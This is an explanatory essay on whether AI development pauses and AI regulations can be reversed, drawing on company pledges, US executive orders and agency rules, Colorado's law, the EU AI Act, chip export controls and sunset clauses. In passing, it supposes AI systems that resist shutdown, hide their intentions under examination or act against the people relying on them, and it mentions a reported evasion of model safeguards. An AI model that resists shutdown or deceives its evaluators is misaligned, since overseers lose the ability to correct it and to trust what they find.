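# Whether AI pauses and regulations can be reversed when development cannot

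## What it means to undo a restriction or a technology

An AI pause is a temporary halt to building more capable artificial intelligence. Companies can agree to one among themselves, or governments can impose one by law. The best-known proposal is an open letter from March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, asked developers to stop their largest experiments for six months. Thousands of people signed it. Other proposals go much further, up to an indefinite worldwide ban. People disagree about these proposals partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. They also disagree about whether an unnecessary pause or a dangerous system would be easier to undo.

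Supporters of a pause argue that it can be reversed when development cannot. If governments halt development and the danger turns out to be imaginary, they can lift the halt, and companies can go back to work after some years of delay. If development continues and the danger turns out to be real, thousands of people may already hold copies of the system, or the system may resist shutdown, and no later decision can restore the earlier position. Anthony Aguirre, in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), described superhuman general-purpose AI as a gate that humanity would open irrevocably, and proposed an indefinite limit on computation to keep it shut. In *The choice before us*, Aguirre (2025) added that if people later decide to go further, with strong safety guarantees, "that option continues to be ours to pursue".

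This argument can hold even if catastrophe is unlikely. Economists use the term option value for the benefit of deciding later with better information, and keeping an option open can be worth some sacrifice even if you will probably never use it. But the argument holds only if someone can actually lift the pause and people learn something while they wait.

Critics dispute that a pause can easily be reversed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists ways a pause could backfire, two of which concern its ending. One is that a pause politicians present as brief "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that they keep extending it without ever making it permanent. The other is that they lift it after chips and methods have improved, and developers jump ahead all at once instead of moving in steps that society can adapt to, a problem usually called compute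 overhang. These risks reinforce each other, because a longer pause is more dangerous to end, which strengthens the case for extending it again.

Bostrom adds that repealing a pause cannot bring back the people who died during it. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and a safe superintelligence might have saved some of them. That calculation counts only people now alive. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, objects that leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission. He thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile if the world could start and stop it rationally, but the critics doubt that it could.

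### Models, training, weights and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, which in practice is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training is the process that sets the weights. Computers repeatedly run the network on enormous amounts of text and other data, measure how far its output falls short, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the next attempt. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run the model.

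Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> of them, and reports that the largest training runs had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years. Since more training compute has tended to produce more capable models, proposals to restrict frontier models, the most capable of their day, often set the limit by training compute. *Pause For Thought*, a survey of a 2023 debate about pausing, gives "more training compute than GPT-4" as an example of what participating governments would ban.

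Training is expensive and hard to hide. As Carlsmith points out, the most advanced chips depend on a handful of companies, and large training runs need large data centres. Copying the finished weights, however, costs almost nothing. So a government has a fair chance of stopping the next training run, but very little chance of collecting every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights. Much of the claim that pauses are reversible and releases aren't depends on this difference in cost. The claim is weaker for a hosted model, which users reach over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

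### Pauses, moratoria and ordinary regulation

A moratorium is a declared suspension of an activity, with or without an end date. An AI pause can be a moratorium or a single company's decision to wait. Ordinary regulation lets the activity continue under conditions. For example, aircraft makers keep building aircraft, and an agency certifies them.

Restrictions differ in what it takes to end them. A company that pauses while it leads the field can restart whenever it likes. Bostrom regards this kind of pause as self-limiting, because the reason for it disappears once a competitor catches up. He also notes that leads are currently a matter of months, so the pause would provide little extra time. A government moratorium lasts until the government acts to end it. Ending an international prohibition requires several governments to act, and Bostrom thinks this kind is the most likely to become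 entrenched if enforcement is tight, since nobody would still be developing AI and putting pressure on the rest. Under regulation, there may be no single moment when the restriction is lifted, because the regulator approves systems one at a time.

In Carlsmith's traffic-light terms, a regime that only stops development has "red-lighting" but no way to "green-light" the next step. Some advocates accept that for now. *What happens after we stop AI*, which supports stopping, says that a plan for afterwards would be good to have but that its absence shouldn't delay a stop: "I think we can sort stuff out later." That may be the right order of priorities if the danger is close enough, but it weakens the claim that a pause is the reversible choice, because nobody has yet said who would reverse it or on what grounds.

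### Formal and effective reversal

Formal reversal happens when a legislature repeals a rule or a company withdraws a product. Effective reversal happens when the world returns close to the state it would have been in without the rule or product. A formal reversal can leave much of the original effect in place. For example, a developer that removes its published model weights from its website has formally reversed the release, but everyone who downloaded the weights can keep using them.

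Repealing a restriction also leaves in place the habits and institutions that grew up around it. Matthew Barnett, a critic of long pauses, offers East Germany as a warning about the kind of surveillance that a long AI ban might require. Reunification formally ended the East German state, yet decades later people in the east remain more likely to vote for socialist politicians. The analogy is loose, since an AI pause need not resemble a one-party state, but the general point about repeal still holds.

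*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an episode that comes much closer to effective reversal, of both a release and a restriction. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The same model with some safeguards removed, Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June, in response to a method of evading the safeguards, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. Access returned in stages and was global again on 1 July, after the company had trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the evasion method.

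Within three weeks, a company undid a release and a government undid a restriction. Neither reversal was quite complete or free of disruption. Users went without the models for up to nineteen days, Anthropic had to build something new, and Fable 5 came back with a filter it had not had before. The company also had little power to end the episode itself. The government never published the directive or stated its legal basis, so outsiders had no text to consult to work out what would satisfy it.

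In every case like this, reversibility is a matter of degree that depends on cost, duration and who decides. Working on environmental policy, Verbruggen (2013) proposed a scale in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*. It runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with true irreversibility only at the far end. A decision's place on the scale depends on three variables: how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and whether something else can substitute for what was lost. The June suspension was relatively reversible on all three. It was short, the fix was a classifier, and Anthropic argued that other public models offered comparable capability. A twenty-year global ban under the same legal wording would be far harder to reverse, because the cost of revoking a decision changes with time.

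Verbruggen's variables do not include who decides on a reversal, which matters for laws. A reversal can be easy and still not happen because the people with the power to make it keep finding reasons to wait. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who thinks "not today" each day. He expects competition between several developers to prevent endless delay, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

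Effective reversal also depends on what would have happened anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the decision to publish a model's weights, starting from the observation that withholding them delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability. If a rival would publish an equivalent model in four months, an irrevocable release changes who holds the capability only for those four months. Some irrevocable releases are therefore less significant than they sound, but they could still do permanent harm, for example by enabling an attack during those months. Commey finds that irreversible losses can change which release policy comes out best.

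Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed how environmental researchers use "irreversible" and found that it often expresses a value judgement as well as a description. Similarly, in arguments about AI, "we can't go back" sometimes means that going back is impossible and sometimes that it would be expensive, or that nobody would want to.

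### Barnett's case that pauses harden

In the 2023 debate that *Pause For Thought* surveys, Barnett observed that moratoria on technology seem either to end quickly, like the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, or to become bans, like the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests, which a treaty made law in 1963. He estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society will impose an indefinite pause on AI.

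His definition of that outcome requires legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable end date, though they need not last for ever. He defined advanced AI as systems able to do nearly all human intellectual work for under $25 per hour's worth of thinking.

He saw three routes to an indefinite ban. Governments might write one into law from the start. They might extend a temporary ban, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became part of a plan to close every plant. Or they might regulate so strictly that they ban the technology in practice. He cited the United States, where building nuclear plants stayed legal but capacity barely grew after 1990. He thought extension would be the default for AI. If the law requires proof that a system is safe, developers might fail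 to provide it for decades, because a system might hide its intentions even under close examination.

The estimate is a personal judgement with a wide range. Two of the three routes don't begin with a temporary pause, so the estimate is not the probability that such a pause would become permanent.

The argument also contains a tension. Barnett holds that a long pause would be very hard to sustain, and would probably take something like a world government, because chips get cheaper, methods improve, and any country that abandoned the pause could become enormously rich. But a pause that hard to sustain will tend to end even if nobody repeals it. *Pause For Thought* reports that most participants expected any pause to be temporary for this sort of reason, though it leaves some doubt, noting that Californians a century ago would have been surprised to learn that their state could more or less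 ban building houses. David Manheim, who favoured a moratorium, came away mostly persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it had become irrelevant.

Nora Belrose, another opponent of pausing, expected the question of when to lift a pause to become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. She expected countries outside the agreement to determine the actual deadline, because pressure to lift the pause would mount as they caught up, making a gradual exit difficult. In her scenario a pause ends too abruptly, whereas in Barnett's it ends too late. Which is more likely seems to depend mostly on whether serious competitors remain outside the agreement. A pause is unlikely to last for ever if rivals are catching up, though it may end in a rush, but nothing forces it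 to end if there are no such rivals.

### Whether AI differs from other large changes

Barnett also disputed that keeping options open is a reason to wait. He argued that every action is irreversible in some sense, and that large changes are generally harder to reverse than small ones. The argument for waiting therefore seems to reduce to a rule that societies should delay large changes. Following that rule in the past would have meant pausing the industrial revolution and a good deal of social and moral progress.

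One reply is that a good outcome doesn't show that caution would have been wrong beforehand. Another is that people in the eighteenth century probably couldn't have learned much by waiting, whereas researchers can study existing AI systems while they delay building stronger ones. Both replies are somewhat persuasive, but neither explains why AI would be harder to undo than steam power.

Pause advocates argue that AI development has points of no return. The central one is automated AI research. Once AI systems do the research that improves AI, each generation can speed up the next, and the people nominally in charge may come to rely on simplified explanations of methods they no longer understand. Other points of no return arrive more gradually. A state might come to depend on AI for its economy or armed forces, then find that removing it would be too inconvenient or would mean falling behind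 a rival.

Of these, automated research most clearly separates AI from earlier technology, since steam engines did not design better steam engines without engineers. Economic and military dependence, however, was also a feature of industrialisation. A nineteenth-century power that gave up steel and railways would have been vulnerable to its neighbours, and Barnett can fairly reply that this sort of lock-in turned out tolerably. Advocates who argue from dependence on AI therefore need a further premise, such as that the systems might act against the people who rely on them.

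If such points exist, the difficulty is deciding when to pause. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) argues against waiting until AI matches human ability. If that is right, the option to pause can itself be lost. Bostrom favours a late pause because researchers learn far more about safety when they can test the actual system. They probably do learn more from a month of pause at that stage, but automated research may already be under way by then.

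## How AI rules are repealed, from company pledges to statutes

How easy a restriction is to lift depends first on its type. A company can drop a promise at a board meeting, but to change a European Union law, the European Commission must propose the change and the Parliament and Council must agree to it. Since 2023, companies and governments have withdrawn, delayed or weakened AI rules of nearly every kind between these two.

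### Company pledges

A voluntary pledge is the easiest restriction to end. In September 2023 Anthropic promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. The company can change the policy without involving a regulator or court, as long as its board approves the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors.

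Anthropic revised the policy several times. The largest change came in February 2026, when the third version dropped the promise to stop regardless of what competitors did. Under the new version, the company would delay development if it believed that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that the world might become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued. Bostrom's point that a leader's pause is self-limiting applies here, except that Anthropic dropped the promise before any pause had begun.

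The change restored Anthropic's freedom to train in practice as well as on paper. The company probably lost some credibility. Competitors deciding whether to match a future pledge now know that Anthropic has rewritten an earlier one.

### Executive orders and orders to one company

A US president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing another, without a vote or a waiting period. President Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023 required developers, among other things, to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

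Dealing with the work agencies had done under the order took longer than revoking it. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order requiring agencies to review all of that work and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Some of it survived in another form. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Much less remained of the reporting duty, because the department had proposed a permanent rule but never finished it. The reversal was fairly effective, partly because the order was less than fifteen months old.

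Regulators can also issue orders to a single company, and these can end quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. In April the authority published its conditions for lifting the order, including clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. OpenAI restored access to almost the same product on 28 April, after about four weeks. Fable 5's users similarly got back almost the same product after nineteen days in 2026. Four weeks is too short for many people to build businesses or habits around a ban.

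### Agency rules

An agency generally has to repeal a rule the same way it made it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, it publishes a proposal, invites comments, considers them, and issues a final rule with its reasons. This often takes a year or more. Anyone the repeal harms can then sue, and the agency has to defend its reasoning in court.

The leading case on rescinding agency rules concerns car safety. In 1977 the US Transportation Department required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The Reagan administration rescinded the requirement in 1981, arguing that most carmakers would choose belts that owners could easily detach, so the safety benefit was uncertain. The insurer State Farm challenged the decision, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the government because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone, which would have avoided the problem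 of detachable belts. The Court held that an agency needs a reasoned analysis to rescind a rule, just as it does to adopt one.

If an agency restricted AI training after finding that advanced systems were dangerous, then to repeal the restriction it would have to explain on the record why that finding no longer justified it. This should be manageable if researchers had shown that the danger wasn't real. It would be harder if the evidence were still ambiguous and officials had come to think the restriction's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. A later Supreme Court decision, in 2009, made repeal somewhat easier by holding that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one. But the agency must still give good reasons, and more detailed ones if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact.

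Congress can overturn new agency rules faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, sets out how agencies must submit new rules to both houses, which then have 60 days to disapprove them by special procedures. Disapproval needs only a simple majority in each house, but the president must sign the resolution or Congress must override a veto. The rule then loses all force, and the agency may not issue another in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

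Deregulation can therefore be hard to reverse too. In 2001 Congress cancelled a Labor Department rule on workplace injuries from repetitive or awkward movements, and the department has never issued a general replacement. An agency can adopt a new version if it is sufficiently different, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did in 2020 after Congress cancelled its rule on payments by oil and mining companies in 2017. But if a president issued an AI safety rule late in a term, a new Congress and president could cancel it within months and leave later administrations unable to reissue anything close to it.

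The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in its last week. The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips across much of the world, and licences for the weights of the most advanced models. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule ended in practice for exporters that day, but it stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. The department sent a formal repeal to the White House for review in February 2026, then withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

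In May 2026 GAO concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. Congress could have cancelled the policy and barred the department from adopting a similar one, but only with the signature of the president whose policy it was or enough votes to override a veto.

The department rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the press release. It could have repealed the rule almost as quickly as it announced the plan, because the export-control statute exempts it from the usual comment procedure and from most of the court review that State Farm relied on. The most likely reason for the delay is that officials had not decided what should replace the rule.

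The department kept parts of the old rule and added new licence requirements, so the replacement did not restore the position before January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One requirement covers data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Another covers exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for some American buyers. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Companies that had built during the looser period got relief, but it was less secure than it might have been under a formal repeal.

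### Statutes and veto players

Changing a statute requires a vote of the legislature, so more people have to agree. Political scientists call each person or body that must agree to a change in the law a veto player. For a US federal statute, the veto players are normally the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote, so 41 senators can block a repeal.

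Suppose three veto players rate AI laws from 0, meaning no restriction, to 10, a total ban, and each prefers the law closest to its ideal. The House wants 3, the president wants 5 and the Senate wants 7, while the current law is at 6. The House and the president would prefer a looser law, but the Senate would veto any loosening because it would move the law further from 7, so the law stays at 6.

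Reassuring evidence then lowers each ideal by two points, to 1 for the House, 3 for the president and 5 for the Senate. All three now want a looser law than the existing one, which is at 6. But the Senate will reject anything below 4, because that would be further from its ideal than the existing law is. The new law must therefore be at least 4, although the House and the president both want a lower number.

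If there had been no law, the House, which wants 1, would have rejected anything above 2 as worse than nothing. So the same three players, with the same beliefs and evidence, end up at 4 or more if a strict law already exists and at 2 or less if it doesn't. The gap comes entirely from the need for agreement, since nobody in this example has become attached to the law or profits from keeping it.

When veto players do agree, a statute can change quickly. In May 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take steps against discrimination by AI systems that influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators failed to agree on a rewrite in 2025, so they postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 27 April 2026, a federal court blocked enforcement while a lawsuit continued (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

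The legislature then replaced the law in two weeks. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the bill on 1 May, the Senate first passed it by 34 votes to 1, the House passed it by 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship. One of the bill's sponsors, Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 law.

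The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 and focuses on notices to consumers, record-keeping and human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before going to court. In October 2026 the state was still drafting the detailed rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and any obligation to follow them.

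Colorado never implemented the original law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so legislators had few effects to reverse beyond whatever companies had spent preparing. They also replaced it with a narrower law instead of leaving no law in place.

### The EU AI Act

On paper, a European Union regulation is the hardest of these instruments to change. The European Commission must first propose an amendment. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then vote on it. Approval in the Council usually requires 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Advisory bodies also give opinions during the process.

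The EU published its AI Act in July 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. But the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*.

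In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators had hoped for agreement in late April, but Mondaq reports that they disagreed over AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have begun. The process took about eight months, which is fast for the EU, and the approaching deadline put everyone under pressure to finish.

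The amended Act postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, but repeals neither. Lawmakers also added two prohibitions, including one on apps that generate fake nude images of people. Authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act on schedule in August 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, called the amendments "more cosmetic than real".

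The delay let companies carry on as before, but it will expire while the duties remain in law. If lawmakers do nothing, the high-risk rules will apply in 2027 and 2028, and postponing them again would take another proposal and another round of votes. A pause law could be written to continue until lawmakers repealed it or to end automatically on a set date. If it ended automatically, its opponents would not have to pass a repeal.

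### Chip controls as a test of effective reversal

The sale of Nvidia's chips to China is the best test so far of whether lifting an AI restriction restores the situation that existed before it. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began restricting exports to China of the most powerful chips from Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. It tightened the limits in 2023 and again in 2025. In December 2025, Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a powerful Hopper-generation chip that is not Nvidia's newest.

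The department carried this out the following month, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. To get a licence, buyers had to screen remote users, and an independent laboratory had to test every shipment. The chips also passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

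Nvidia did not regain its earlier share of the Chinese market even after the H200 rule was loosened in January 2026. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the company had held about 95% of that market before the controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 34% in the first half of 2026, against 28% for the Chinese company Huawei, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier, which implies that it shipped roughly 1.2 million in the first half of 2025.

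The relaxation allowed Nvidia to sell $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). But on 17 November 2026, the day after the Commerce Department filed its new restrictions on remote access, the company said it was no longer shipping the chips and its forecasts included no further sales. Trump had agreed to the sales less than a year earlier.

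Export controls were only one cause of Nvidia's decline. By the time Trump allowed H200 sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips, and Chinese companies needed approval to import Nvidia's. China had been subsidising its chip industry since long before 2022, so Nvidia would probably have lost some market share without the controls. Huang opposed the controls, and the 95% figure may not measure the same market as IDC's. It is unclear how much of the decline the controls caused.

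The reversal of US chip export controls looks mostly formal. For three years, the controls gave Chinese chipmakers revenue and experience from customers who could not buy Nvidia's best products. They also gave Beijing a reason to avoid depending on American suppliers. A new US licensing policy could not undo any of that. Supporters of the controls might answer that limiting China's computing power was worth the loss of Nvidia's market share. That is a reason to impose controls, but lifting them does not restore the lost share.

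### How far these cases apply to a pause

These cases count against the strongest form of Barnett's argument, that AI restrictions tend to become hard to reverse. Companies and governments have dropped or postponed quite a few of them, sometimes within days of deciding to. But Colorado's law, the EU's high-risk duties and most of the AI Diffusion Rule were not yet binding when governments dropped or postponed them. A pause on frontier development might be in force for years before anyone tries to lift it. By then, some of the companies that would lobby for its repeal might have shrunk or moved into other work, and officials might have built careers on enforcing it.

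Supporters of a pause expect governments to lift it once they learn that the danger is small or that researchers have solved it. None of these reversals resulted from such a discovery. Trump disagreed with Biden's policy, Europe's standards arrived late, and Anthropic's competitors kept going. Italy comes closest, since OpenAI regained access by meeting published conditions, but those conditions concerned privacy. These cases give some reason to think that governments could end an AI pause, but very little reason to think that they would end it at the right time. If anything, Anthropic's experience suggests that a pause could end too early.

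The chip controls are most relevant to a pause that covers only some countries. Developers elsewhere would gain customers, staff and experience during the pause and keep them afterward. A well-enforced worldwide pause would leave no outside competitors, but lifting it would require agreement among governments that have much less in common than the two chambers of Colorado's legislature.

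## Laws that expire unless renewed

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of an ordinary restriction can keep it by blocking its repeal. If the restriction has a sunset clause, they have to win a vote to renew it, and opponents can end it just by blocking renewal.

### How an expiry date changes who has to agree

Suppose Congress has restricted AI training, and new evidence convinces the House and the president, but not the Senate, that the restriction is unnecessary. Repealing an ordinary statute requires all three to agree, so the Senate alone can keep the law in force. If the law has a sunset clause, all three must instead agree to renew it, so the House can end it by doing nothing. The Senate could still bargain for renewal by holding up something else the House wants.

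A sunset clause can also end a restriction that is still needed. If both chambers pass a renewal, the president can veto it, and the law then expires unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override. A sunset clause therefore makes a law more likely to end, whether or not it is still needed.

A sunset clause can greatly reduce a law's chance of survival. Suppose each of the three has a 70% chance of wanting the law when the date arrives, independently of the others. An ordinary statute survives unless all three oppose it, so its chance of survival is 1 − 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or about 97%. A law with a sunset clause survives only if all three support it, so its chance is 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 34%. The real gap is usually smaller, because the three often belong to the same party and agree.

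An expiry date also affects what a renewed law contains. In the earlier example of a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a total ban), the Senate could hold out for at least 4 because a strict law already existed. If that law were about to expire, the level would fall to 0 without a deal, so the House would refuse anything above 2. The three would probably renew a much weaker law.

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that legislators should generally prefer temporary laws when responding to a newly recognised risk. They know least about the risk when they first act, and an expiry date makes them decide again with more evidence. Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), made a related argument about laws on new technologies, but put more weight on evaluation. If nobody has studied how a law worked, legislators know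 little more at the renewal vote than they did at the start.

### Whether sunset clauses end laws

The US assault weapons ban, enacted in September 1994 with a ten-year limit, prohibited the manufacture of many semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, then defeated the whole bill. House leaders never held a vote on renewal. The ban expired on 13 September 2004, and Congress has not restored it.

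The US federal assault weapons ban probably ended in 2004 because of its sunset clause. If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would have needed 60 senators to repeal it, and only 47 voted against renewal. The evidence from the ban's ten years in force was less decisive. Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban with federal funding, concluded in 2004 that its effect on gun violence would probably be small at best. People could still own and sell millions of older weapons and magazines, so the ban had not yet had much chance to work.

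Congress has often renewed surveillance powers that were due to expire. It gave sixteen provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made fourteen permanent in March 2006. It kept renewing the other two, plus a third power from 2004, until March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on changes and all three lapsed.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications through American companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and it stayed in force until 2026. In 2024, the Senate missed its midnight deadline before approving the renewal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

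Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. Many members of both parties wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. The House rejected renewals of 18 months and five years, and Congress instead passed an extension to 30 April, as Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) recounts. A second short extension ran to 12 June. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies, and Democrats refused to extend the law, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension and left for a recess, Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports.

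Surveillance under Section 702 of FISA did not stop when its legal authority expired. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the 2008 law keeps existing court orders in force until they run out. A court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need a separate order, with evidence, for each target. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), so the programme could not continue in anything like its present form.

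In early December, Section 702 was still lapsed, and its supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden wanted major reforms first. The law may return before its expiry has much practical effect.

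Renewal deadlines can also lead legislators to amend a law they keep. In the 2024 renewal, Congress turned the FBI's own procedures for approving searches of Americans' messages into legal requirements, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* describes. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The deadline doesn't explain the whole drop, because the FBI had adopted the procedures itself, but it gave Congress an occasion to make them binding.

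US states have tried expiry dates on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which state agencies would close unless legislators renewed them after a review. By 1981, 36 states had passed similar laws. Richard Kearney surveyed the results in 1990 and found that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much time. Texas kept its system, and since 1977 it has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more.

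Many states scheduled their occupational licensing boards to expire unless renewed, but the reviews have done little to remove licensing requirements. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), found only eight cases in about forty years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation, and states reversed some of those decisions. Licensed barbers or interior designers have a strong reason to attend the review hearings, while the customers who pay slightly higher prices usually don't attend.

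Most of the restrictions that survived had organised defenders, such as licensed workers or intelligence agencies, while the assault weapons ban had organised opponents. An AI pause would probably be more like the weapons ban, because the companies it stopped would be rich and eager to restart. That could change if the pause lasted long enough for those companies to shrink, or if security agencies came to value it for holding back rivals.

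### What expiry dates cost

Each renewal gives lobbyists a date to prepare for. Congress created a temporary tax credit for corporate research in 1981 and extended it sixteen times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies that wanted the credit had to keep asking for it. With an AI pause, developers would campaign for expiry and safety groups for renewal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects the same internationally, where the end of a fixed term would give outside groups a single decision to focus on.

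An expiry date also affects what companies do before it arrives. A company that expects a rule to lapse next year has little reason to invest in complying with it, or to accept a compromise that would last longer. Finke adds that AI developers who are confident a limit won't be renewed could spend the remaining time preparing to expand. They could buy chips, collect data and plan a large training run for the first permitted day, so the pause might end with a jump in capability. Governments could restrict the preparations too, but that would make the agreement harder to enforce.

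Laws can also lapse because of an unrelated dispute. Section 702 faced serious objections about privacy, but a dispute over an appointment finally prevented its renewal. Trump then picked a different nominee, Jay Clayton. WOKV reported that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said "lots of pain might have been avoided" if Clayton had been the choice a week earlier. A safety restriction on AI could lapse in the same way.

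The transition provision in the 2008 law gave Congress about nine months after the missed deadline to reconsider before the surveillance had to stop. An AI law could similarly keep its limits in force for a few months after expiry, which would give supporters time to fix an accidental lapse. But the grace period would also extend a pause that legislators had deliberately allowed to end.

Expiry is a bigger danger in an international agreement, because more parties may have to agree to renew it. Finke considers an agreement among China and the members of NATO, 33 states in all. If renewal required unanimity, and each state had an independent 98% chance of agreeing, the agreement would survive its first deadline only about half the time. Renewal by majority would be much safer, though a state that lost the vote might leave.

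### Fixed-length pauses for AI

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months", and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not do so quickly. The letter contained no expiry date. It also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable, a condition that could take much longer than six months to meet.

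No leading developer paused in response, so the letter provides no evidence about whether a six-month pause would have ended on time. It also left open whether companies should restart after six months if the safety work was unfinished. A law would need to settle this. If the pause ended automatically, developers might restart before the safety work was done. If it continued by default, six months would be only its minimum length.

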